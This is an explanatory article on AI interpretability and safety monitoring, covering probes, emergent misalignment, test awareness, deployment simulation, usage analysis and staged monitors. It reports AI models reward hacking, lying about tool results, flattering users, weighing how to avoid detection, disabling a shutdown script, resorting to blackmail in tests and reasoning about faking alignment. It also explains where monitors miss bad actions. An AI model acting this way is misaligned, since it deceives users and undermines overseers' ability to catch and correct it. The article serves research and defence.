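Researchers who know which property they are looking for can use a probe, a small classifier that detects it. They collect activations from examples with and without the property and train the probe to tell the two sets apart. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and flags the property if the total exceeds a threshold. This takes little computation because the model has already produced the activations.

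According to Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, Anthropic uses probes as guardrails that can flag problems before an answer reaches the user. OpenAI uses similar classifiers as a first filter on its agents' work. In September 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire reported that a clear internal signal accompanies reward hacking. Its *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect this signal as the cheating happens.

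Two months later Goodfire used such a signal in training. In one experiment, models had to solve mathematics puzzles with access to a file of answers that they were told not to open. Ordinary training taught them to open it almost every time. Goodfire's method rewarded correct answers but also penalised the internal signal, and the company says this sharply reduces cheating. Booth notes that Goodfire has tested it only on models about 1/300th the size of frontier systems. As with training against metagaming, the model might learn to cheat without producing the signal.

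### Emergent misalignment

The best-known use of these methods to explain an unexpected behaviour began with a 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment.

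*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up study, notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open programming model. The effect did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the examples presented insecure code as educational material. The educational examples also contained flaws, so the flaws alone cannot explain the effect.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI first examined how widely the effect occurs. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each question, it wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers and then gave every copy the same 44 test prompts. A grading model counted a reply as misaligned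 only if it showed malicious intent towards people or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

Every set of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, and none of the correct sets did. One copy, trained on bad car maintenance advice, included robbing a bank among its suggestions when a user asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones, which is a problem because subtle errors are harder to catch when checking training data.

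The researchers also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, by rewarding OpenAI's o3-mini for wrong answers. Because a reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written example, they suspected that training was drawing on something already present in the model. In its chain of thought, the retrained model sometimes adopted another character, such as a "bad boy persona".

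### The persona feature

To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues compared its activations before and after fine-tuning, a method called model diffing:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from the model's middle layer, using part of its pretraining text.
2. They ran the 44 test prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning, and calculated how much the average strength of each feature had risen. This gave them 1,000 candidates.
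3. They steered the original GPT-4o with each candidate. They kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving no more than 10% of answers incoherent.
4. They read the texts in which those ten features were strongest.

The feature with the strongest effect was most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Several of the others were related to sarcasm. When the researchers added the toxic persona direction to the original GPT-4o, the model answered like a comically evil character. When they subtracted it from the misaligned copies, the misalignment largely went away. Together, these results are good evidence that the feature helps cause the behaviour.

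Wang and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. Pretraining text contains many kinds of character, and a model learns to imitate them. A villainous character is more likely than a helpful one to give bad advice, so training on bad advice strengthens the model's tendency to act like a villain in other ways too. The results don't fit this explanation neatly, since steering with the toxic persona produced more recommendations of illegal acts but no more factual errors, while one of the sarcasm features did produce factual errors.

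Fine-tuning changes many things at once, which weakens this kind of comparison. Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, argue that a list of altered features does not show which changes are specific to the training under study. A model trained on bad medical advice will have stronger medical features whether or not it has become malicious. They call for placebo controls. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) uses one, comparing the misaligned model with a copy trained on harmless data from the same subject, so that changes due to the subject cancel out.

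Another follow-up, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), tested whether the persona exists before the narrow training. The researchers extracted the persona from a model that had not yet been trained to misbehave, then intervened on it to see whether it caused the misalignment, with random controls. The results support the view that narrow training strengthens a persona the model already had.

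### An early warning

Wang and colleagues then mixed correct and incorrect answers in different proportions, keeping the total at 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared with health advice when 25% of the answers were incorrect, and with code when 75% were. But the toxic persona feature had already risen substantially at 5% incorrect answers, when the misalignment score was still zero.

The feature, which researchers had found by studying a different fault, was also stronger in a model that had learned to reward hack on real programming tasks. That model scored zero on the main misalignment test, but other tests found more deception and more sabotage of oversight, which the stronger feature hinted at.

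This kind of misalignment was easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the copy trained on insecure code on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each, after which only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead left 0.5% misaligned, though that model remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. The researchers caution that other kinds of misalignment may be harder to reverse.

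They also describe their study as a relatively simple case. They knew what the misbehaviour looked like, had prompts that reliably produced it, and compared the model before and after a short, narrow round of training. When they ignored the test prompts and looked only at activity on the training data, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features still ranked among the 100 features whose activity had risen most. An auditor who didn't know what was wrong could read through 100 features, but would have to guess which ones mattered.

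Full post-training of a frontier model lasts much longer and changes the model far more, so an autoencoder trained on the earlier version may fit the later one badly. Wang and colleagues suggest that researchers may instead need crosscoders, which can learn a shared set of features for both versions.

### Turning activity into text

A person still has to interpret the results from features and probes. In May 2026 Anthropic introduced a method that describes activations in ordinary sentences. The method, explained in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), uses three copies of a model. The first is the model under study, which stays unchanged. The second takes an activation from the first and writes a description of it. The third receives only the description and tries to rebuild the original activation. Training rewards the second and third copies when the rebuilt version is close to the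 original, so the description has to contain information about the activation.

In one test, Claude had the chance to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. It declined, and nothing it wrote suggested that it suspected a test. Yet the descriptions of its activations included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me." Anthropic then looked for similar signs elsewhere:

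| Where Claude was working | Share with signs of test awareness in the descriptions |
|---|---|
| A test of destructive actions during coding | 16% |
| SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark | 26% of problems |
| Real conversations from users who had allowed training on them | Under 1% |

In the coding test, Claude never mentioned its suspicion. The low figure for real conversations suggests that the tool doesn't describe everything as a test. But benchmark problems differ from ordinary chats in many ways, and nobody knows the true rates, so the percentages are more useful for comparison than as estimates of those rates.

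The tool has also helped researchers explain odd behaviour. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and the tool's descriptions helped researchers find the training data responsible. When Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, the descriptions indicated that it was considering how to avoid detection.

Anthropic also tried the method on its version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a planted hidden goal. Earlier interpretability tools had helped auditors mainly by leading them to the training data that implanted the goal. Without access to that data, auditors using the method found the goal in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for auditors using other tools.

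The descriptions can be wrong. One claimed that a text contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" when it did not. Anyone can catch that error by checking the text, but no one can check a claim about the model's reasoning in a similar way. Training rewards descriptions for helping another model rebuild a list of numbers. It does not directly reward them for being faithful, as Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

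Dubach (2026) adds in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* that the style of an inner monologue is partly an artefact. Anthropic started the training with examples in which Claude Opus 4.5 imagined what a model's thoughts would sound like, and a penalty then kept later descriptions close to that style. A sentence such as "This feels like a constructed scenario" may therefore correctly report the model's suspicion but mislead readers about how the model represents it. Anthropic looks for themes that recur across many descriptions and tries to confirm them by other methods before fully trusting them.

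Computation is a further limit, because the tool generates hundreds of tokens for every activation it reads. The Jacobian lens, another Anthropic method, needs only one linear calculation at each layer to read out the concepts the model represents there. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that largely discards groups of activations that give poor readings. It was more reliable at finding the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, though they present the result as preliminary.

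### Can partial readings be trusted?

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and was disappointed by the results. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain that an autoencoder's features never add up exactly to the original activations, and that nobody knows how much the missing part matters. It could contain what an auditor needs. The team had also expected probes built on these features to handle unfamiliar kinds of text better than ordinary probes, but they mostly didn't. It concluded that autoencoders are powerful for discovering things nobody was looking for, but that simpler tools work better when researchers know their target.

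A probe can mislead by detecting something that tends to accompany the target instead of the target itself. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that recognises only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now". It would score very well on a benchmark full of such thoughts but miss real strategic deception.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post criticising the DeepMind team's approach, argues that activity-to-text tools fail at both explanation and monitoring, because they can make up the thinking they are supposed to detect and because nobody can trace a description back to a particular part of the activation.

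An imperfect reading of a model's internal activity can still be useful if it fails in different cases from the other checks. Suppose a monitor that reads the chain of thought misses 20% of bad actions, and a probe that reads internal activity misses 30%. If their failures are independent, only 6% of bad actions will get past both. If the probe also misses everything the monitor misses, 20% will still get through and the probe adds nothing. The probe's value therefore depends on whether it still works when a model keeps its reasoning out of the text. Anthropic found test awareness that was not expressed in the text, which suggests that internal readings can work in such cases at least some of the time.

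Nanda and colleagues cite the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a practical success. The model's rate of misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0%, but it rose to roughly 8% when researchers used steering to suppress the model's awareness of being tested. Steering also alters the model in other ways, so the rate in real use may differ, but the 0% result alone would not have revealed a problem. Sparse autoencoder features were no better at suppressing test awareness than a simpler steering method.

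Researchers do not always need to examine a model's activations to explain its behaviour. The DeepMind team did not need to when it investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it had finished a set of mathematics problems. The model's chain of thought suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

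### Less ambitious aims

Many interpretability researchers once hoped to reverse-engineer a whole network so that they could check all its reasoning for danger. In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues announced that their team had largely given up this goal to work on specific safety problems where it could measure progress. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, summarised him as believing that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead". One critic objected that major discoveries usually come from curiosity and that nobody can predict their uses. Nanda and colleagues agree that some researchers should continue open-ended work, but think that too many prefer it.

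The same team still released its largest set of tools later that month. Google DeepMind (2025) says that Gemma Scope 2 covers every size of its open Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and that producing it involved storing about 110 petabytes of data. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says the release includes sparse autoencoders for every layer, with versions for the chat models. Outside researchers can use it to study unwanted behaviour in the Gemma models without building the tools themselves, but it doesn't cover Google's more capable Gemini models.

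Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that the team had moved away from trying to fully explain neural networks and towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Full explanations had proved difficult, while translating the networks' activity into text was proving practical.

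The team's other reasons come from the behaviour of recent models. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Investigators also need to know what a model was considering when it attacked a real system or tried to cover up a forbidden action. Lindsey's team has helped with several of these investigations, including those into the 2026 cybersecurity incidents.

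Anthropic now runs production monitors based on text-translation tools, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. Anthropic still has to rely heavily on what its models write and do, though its interpretability team expects that evidence to become less informative.

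## Evidence from real conversations

Users put a popular chatbot into far more situations than its developer's testers could invent, and the developer has a record of how the model responded. The developer can replay old conversations through a new model before releasing it, then search new conversations after the release for faults its tests missed. In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to ChatGPT within days because of such a fault.

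### A fault that users liked

The update made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* uses the term for a model that single-mindedly pursues human approval. According to OpenAI's post-mortem a week later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

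OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including one that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward. Its early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The new version had generally done well on the standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who chat with each new model said that it felt slightly off, but none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time without adding a test for it to the release process. It released the new version because of the users' reactions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

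OpenAI finished rolling out the GPT‑4o update on a Friday, and by Sunday early usage and feedback showed that something was wrong. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when A/B test results look good.

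A/B tests are poorly suited to finding a fault like this because they measure what users like. To find it before release, OpenAI would have needed to judge the model's replies to ordinary users by some other standard.

### Replaying old conversations through a new model

In June 2026, OpenAI described a way to do this called Deployment Simulation. Suppose OpenAI is about to release GPT-5.4 and has conversations between users and GPT-5.2. It picks a user's message at random, keeps the conversation up to that point, and has GPT-5.4 write the next reply in place of GPT-5.2's. Repeating this many times gives OpenAI a sample of how GPT-5.4 would answer the things people actually ask.

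An automated auditor searches these replies for new kinds of fault. OpenAI adds any important ones to its list of known faults, and a grading model measures how often each fault on the list occurs. OpenAI uses these rates as its forecast of how often the faults will occur after release. Once the model is released, OpenAI grades real conversations the same way to check the forecast.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. Eleven of the 20 categories they tracked covered harmful content, such as hate, extremism and encouraging a user's emotional dependence. The other nine covered evaluation awareness and misaligned behaviour, such as inventing facts or lying about a tool's results.

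The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts before its release in March 2026, then improved the simulation and registered new ones in April. They had not yet looked at the real rates, so they could not fit the new forecasts to them. But a developer deciding whether to release the model would have had only the first forecasts.

One advantage of the method is that the simulated conversations look real to the model. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of them as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and about 99% or more of traditional tests.

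### How accurate were the forecasts?

OpenAI's most prominent result comes from only 13 cases, in which the rate of some kind of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for OpenAI's existing set of difficult prompts, which had caused earlier models to misbehave.

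Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were on extremism, where every model scored zero, so the prompts could not show a change. With small changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts were right in 16.

The forecasts of exact rates were also fairly close. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so for a fault that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast might be 15 or 6.7 times. Across 60 forecasts, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

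That correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some faults are more than a hundred times as common as others, and anyone who knows roughly which are common will get a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming that the rates had not changed since GPT-5.2.

In their own statistical test, Williams and colleagues also found no overall gain from the simulation over assuming that the previous model's rates would stay the same. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories. It did better where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, coming closer in 8 of those 11 categories. Developers most need to know about these changes, but they can't tell beforehand which categories will have them.

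The results for individual faults show how uneven the forecasts were. The rates below are per 100,000 replies.

| Fault | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
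| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools three times as often as GPT-5.2. It also predicted that invented facts would become half as common, but they became more common.

### Calculator hacking

The worst forecast concerned a behaviour that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model used its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search, so a user could easily think it had looked something up. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking and treats it as a form of reward hacking.

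It was the only significant new kind of misalignment that OpenAI knew of in ChatGPT conversations with these models. When the researchers later simulated GPT-5.1's release, their automated auditor detected it, so the method would have revealed the fault before the model's actual release. Williams and colleagues call this limited evidence because it rests on one fairly common behaviour.

Finding the fault was easier than predicting how often it would occur. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Based on the forecast, OpenAI would have expected the fault to almost disappear, but it became three times as common.

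To find out why, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the real rates, but the largest errors remained, so the main cause was the simulation and not a change in what users were asking. Without that problem, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the software they used to generate the replies differed too much from ChatGPT's, and say they have since fixed this.

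Simulation is harder when the model works as an agent. A coding task can involve hundreds of actions that depend on files and services that have since changed, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore has a second model simulate the tools' responses. In a test on tasks from its own staff, it gave the second model the original conversation, a copy of the code from the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A judge shown one real and one simulated continuation mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing and up from 11.6% without these resources.

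OpenAI now uses replays in its release process. For GPT-5.5, it replayed recent conversations with GPT-5.4. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks produced about half as many serious misalignment flags for Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Rare faults

A sample of real conversations is most informative about common faults. The chance of seeing a fault at least once follows the same formula as repeated attempts at a hacking task, with replies in place of attempts:

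| Rate of the fault | Chance of seeing it in 100,000 replies | Chance in 1 million replies | Replies needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in 100,000 | 95% | Almost 100% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 200,000 | 39% | 99% | 600,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 1% | 10% | 30 million |

An auditor may not notice something new if it appears only once. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would reliably recognise a new fault only if it appeared at least ten times. A fault is nearly certain to appear ten times in a sample of 700,000 replies if it occurs about 3 times in 100,000, which gives an average of about 20 cases per sample. If one appearance were enough, 100,000 replies would be sufficient to detect a fault that common. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

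If 500 million people each sent one message a week, a fault that occurs once in 10 million replies would appear about 50 times a week. That may not matter much if the fault is a rude remark, but if it is practical help with a deadly weapon, one case could be too many. A simulation of a million replies would have about a 90% chance of missing the fault.

Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the bias. If every case of a 1-in-10-million fault occurs in an identifiable 1% of conversations, the rate within that 1% is 1 in 100,000. Researchers would then need to sample 300,000 replies, rather than 30 million, for a 95% chance of seeing the fault. But someone first has to work out which conversations are risky.

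A larger sample also cannot make up for requests missing from the old conversations. People have little reason to keep asking a model for something it cannot do, so conversations with the old model may contain few requests that would reveal a new ability in its successor. The method is therefore better suited to finding changes in propensity than to finding emergent abilities.

The simulation also covers only one reply at a time. If a new model gradually became more sycophantic over a long conversation, the replay might miss it, because the old model wrote all the earlier replies. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve its estimates.

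### Looking for users whose mood gets worse

Once a model is in use, its developer can search its conversations for faults. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to read past ChatGPT conversations and pick out those in which the user became more upset or frustrated. The models then judge whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might explain the change, and group similar cases.

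Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. In one, a user who had just felt a strong earthquake asked where its epicentre was. ChatGPT relied on outdated sources, confidently described a different earthquake, and repeated its answer when the user questioned it. Another user waited hours for work that ChatGPT had promised to do in the background, before it admitted that it could not.

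A third user made an ambiguous request for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data. ChatGPT didn't ask what the user meant or suggest a backup, and wrote code that deleted entire rows. The user ran it and reported losing all their data. A grader who saw only the code might have passed it, because the wrong assumption became clear only when the user complained.

The reasoning models also identified known differences between ChatGPT's models without being told what to look for. They found that GPT-5 had a less conversational tone than GPT-4o but made fewer untrue statements. This is a useful check, though users had already noticed some of these differences. When Sheahan compared the judges with human experts, GPT-5 did better than o3, which did better than o1. Problems were more common in the test set than in ordinary traffic, so a larger share of the judges' flags would probably be false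 alarms in practice.

A user's worsening mood is still a fairly weak signal of a violation. If it occurred in 5% of conversations and doubled the chance of a violation, those conversations would contain only about 10% of all violations. The method is also poorly suited to finding faults like GPT-4o's sycophancy, since people tend not to get upset when a model agrees with them. The judges found some problems that users seemed not to have noticed, but only in conversations where the user's mood had worsened.

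When an agent misbehaves, the damage may be done before a user reacts. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI began running misalignment monitors on all external use that involves tools.

### Finding patterns across conversations

Anthropic studies usage with a tool that groups conversations by what they have in common. The company introduced it in *Clio* (Anthropic, 2024) and renamed it Anthropic Insights in August 2026. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) explain in *Clio* how it works. Claude answers a question about each conversation, such as what task the user wants done. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and groups answers whose numbers are similar. Claude then writes a title and summary for each group, so analysts can browse the groups without reading the conversations.

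Analysing 100,000 conversations this way cost about $49. In a test on almost 20,000 artificial conversations, the tool recovered the subject categories with 94% accuracy.

Grouping conversations can reveal misuse that is invisible in any one of them. Clio found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts belonged to a coordinated spam operation, and Anthropic removed them. Clio also revealed mistakes in the company's automated filters, which often missed requests to translate sexually explicit text and wrongly flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters.

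When Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained the ability to operate a computer in October 2024, Anthropic used Clio to look for abilities and harms that its tests had missed. As a result, it refined its safeguards and took action against some accounts. Tamkin and colleagues give no example of an unexpected ability found this way, and most of their published findings concern users' behaviour rather than the model's.

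Researchers can also use the tool to study Claude's behaviour. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR each studied about 250,000 conversations through the tool's summaries. The Stanford group found that people gave Claude consequential work (work that affects others or is hard to undo) in more than half of conversations. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves. Faults in ordinary conversations may therefore matter more than developers had assumed.

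The tool answers questions about behaviour less reliably than questions about subjects. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that Claude will find a problem in every conversation if the question asks for one. Claude's summaries also tend to exaggerate, for example by calling ordinary agreement "uncritical sycophancy". Anthropic had not validated this kind of question in the original study, and it advises against using the groups to measure how common a harm is.

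Mistakes are hard to catch because nobody checks the conversations behind a summary. Anthropic withheld the answers to one of the Oxford group's questions because it strongly suspected that poor wording had made them misleading.

### Privacy

People tell chatbots about their health, relationships and employers' business. For Deployment Simulation, OpenAI used ChatGPT conversations only from users who let it use their data to improve its models, and removed identifying information first. It excluded temporary chats and business customers' conversations, as well as conversations with attached files, which its software could not process. The forecasts are therefore less informative about faults that mainly affect those uses.

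Privacy also limits what outsiders can check. Williams and colleagues tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users had agreed to release. Predictions based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent private data. They correctly identified which of two models would behave better about 64% of the time, better than chance but much less useful than predictions from the private data.

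When Anthropic uses its tool for research, it instructs Claude to leave out private details, discards groups with too few users or conversations, and has Claude check the final summaries. *Urania* (2025) calls these protections heuristic because they have no mathematical guarantee. It proposes a version of the tool with differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect the published result. Tamkin and colleagues had considered such guarantees but found them difficult to apply to detailed written summaries.

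How much private information leaks from summaries of conversations depends on how the summaries are made. *CanaryBench* (2026) planted made-up secrets in 3,000 artificial conversations and then summarised groups of them. Summaries that quoted examples revealed secrets in 50 of the 52 groups that contained any. No groups leaked secrets when each had to contain at least 25 conversations and recognisable personal details were automatically removed.

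Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed that an attacker could plant specially written chats to make a system like Clio reveal sensitive facts from another user's conversation. Anthropic considers such an attack impractical against its published studies, because outsiders learn the questions and dates only afterwards and the planted chats would have to be selected in random sampling. It also gave the pilot's results to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who tried for two weeks and could not identify any user. But they worked from finished summaries, so their result is little evidence against an attack that uses planted chats.

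Discarding small groups protects people but also hides rare behaviour, so Anthropic switches off the minimum group size and the final privacy check for safety investigations. A small number of authorised staff can then trace results back to individual accounts. Even then, Tamkin and colleagues say, the tool is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations. A developer has to check conversations one by one to catch such a case.

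## Monitoring training runs and internal agents

When a developer finds a fault in users' conversations, users have already encountered it. A model can also cause harm before it has any users, because it runs code and uses software tools during training, and the developer's staff may give it access to company systems well before release. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 came from a research model that OpenAI used only internally. It began during cybersecurity tests that OpenAI was not running misalignment monitors on, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language account of the company's monitoring.

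Developers now watch models during reinforcement learning, which can create tendencies that were absent when training began. They also watch models while their own staff use them, because real work can bring out behaviour that no test had provoked. OpenAI paused staff access to one long-running model because it failed in ways that the company's existing tests had not captured (*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026).

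A monitor can examine the model's actions, its chain of thought or its internal activity. Records of actions, such as commands and network connections, show what happened but often not why, and by then the harm may already be done. The chain of thought can reveal a plan before the model carries it out, if the model writes the plan down. Classifiers that read internal activity don't need much compute, so they can run all the time, but a flag from one gives little idea of what the model was trying to do.

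### When cheating spreads

In *From shortcuts to sabotage*, its study of reward hacking in production training, Anthropic found that a model that learned to game badly designed programming exercises also became misaligned in other ways. According to passages quoted by arngrimr in *When 'Successful' Safety Evaluations Become the Trap*, scores on all of Anthropic's misalignment tests rose sharply at the exact point when the model learned to reward hack. Nobody had trained it to do anything those tests measured. When researchers asked the model about its goals, it reasoned about pretending to be aligned.

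The result resembles the emergent misalignment that Betley and colleagues produced by training models on insecure code, except that here the misalignment began with cheating learned in RL. Anthropic was particularly concerned that such models might sabotage safety research, since it expects AI to do much of that research soon.

In a later Anthropic experiment, the misbehaviour stayed within narrower limits. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, in August 2026 Qi and colleagues deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst RL environments they could find. (An environment is a task with its tools and scoring program.) They named the model Hacker Opus and collected dozens of examples of it cheating. But it did no worse than the ordinary Opus on alignment tests unrelated to hacking, benchmarks or grading. For instance, it refused to help with a terrorist plot.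 It would, however, do things it otherwise refused to do when a grader was clearly visible and it was told in the prompt that it would be graded.

These findings differ on how far the damage spreads, and nobody has fully explained why. The earlier study used Claude Sonnet 4 models, which are much weaker than the models of 2026, so the later result may be the better guide to current ones. If so, the risk is highest in training runs and internal tests, which the public never sees, because that is where a model has the most reason to think it is being scored.

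### Anthropic's checks on training

Anthropic examines environments before it trains a model on them. For Claude Mythos Preview, it looked for tasks that a model could game and for instructions that did not match the scoring. It found and fixed many problems this way. Anthropic has not measured how many problems this process misses, but it knows that it trained the model on some bad environments.

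Environments were also checked separately for whether they might teach a model to seek power. Each was rated on whether its task rewarded the model for pursuing goals that reached beyond the task into the wider world, and whether gaining resources or influence would help the model score well. No environment rated highly, and staff who read the highest-rated ones found nothing concerning.

During RL, Anthropic also monitors episodes, the records of the model's attempts at tasks. With Mythos Preview, this turned up familiar kinds of reward hacking and cases where the model tried to gain more access when something blocked it. Anthropic saw no sign of coherent goals unrelated to the task. To find out how much the monitoring might miss, researchers ran a key part of it on examples they knew to be bad. It reliably detected all the datasets they took from earlier studies of emergent misalignment.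 It also flagged about 90% of the reward hacks often enough that staff would have rated them a severe issue in a real run.

That is a good detection rate for known faults, but a developer can detect a fault in training without knowing what it will lead to. Some of the reward hacking loosely resembled the reckless behaviour that Mythos Preview later showed when Anthropic used it internally. The reward hacking raised some concern at the time, but Anthropic could not tell how it would carry over to real work, and has said it was unaware of the level of risk when it first deployed the model internally.

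After the early internal trials, Anthropic added RL environments that tempted the model to take privileges nobody had given it or to destroy things in its way, and penalised it if it did. In some, the misbehaviour had already happened when the model took over, so that it would learn to admit the problem and avoid making it worse. The new environments gave no reward for finishing the task, because such a reward could have encouraged the model to misbehave more discreetly.

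Anthropic tries to keep its monitors and audits out of training, because a model trained directly against a monitor might learn only how to satisfy it, and a clean result would then be weak evidence that the model had no problem. When a monitor or audit reveals a subtle problem, researchers first look for the cause. They then build a simple fixed test that recreates the problem, try remedies on it, and train the model on material unlike either the test or the original case. The method is slow. Anthropic took several months to develop its remedy for models that resorted to blackmail in test scenarios, and it has deliberately left some other problems alone because it has not yet studied their causes closely enough.

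The company admitted errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes during Mythos Preview's development. It did not believe these errors created significant risk with a model that capable, but said the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models.

### Why monitors work in stages

A company's agents take far more actions than its staff could read, and nearly all of them are harmless, so even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose agents take 10 million actions, of which 100 are bad. A detector that uses little compute catches 90% of the bad actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, which gives 90 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones. A stronger model then reviews everything flagged and keeps 90% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones, which leaves 81 true and about 100 false.

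| | Bad actions | Harmless actions |
|---|---|---|
| All actions | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| Flagged by the cheap detector | 90 | About 10,000 |
| Kept by the stronger model | 81 | About 100 |

Fewer than 1 in 100 flags from the first stage are real, and staff who had to read them all would soon stop paying attention. The second stage leaves them about 181 cases to read, of which nearly half are real. The stronger model also reviews only about one action in a thousand, so the developer can use much more computation on each.

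In this example, 19 bad actions never reach a person. The first detector missed ten of them, and a better reviewer could not have caught those ten because it never received them. It therefore makes sense to set the first stage to flag generously and let later stages discard the false alarms.

### From a flag to a pause

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, describes a system of this kind. Activation classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token it produces. If an agent in a training run tries to reach a network that should be closed to it, a classifier can flag a possible problem. The flag goes to a series of automated investigators, each more sophisticated and more expensive to run than the last. They examine the agent's tool use, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events, looking for signs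 such as unauthorised access, data theft or an attempt to defeat safeguards.

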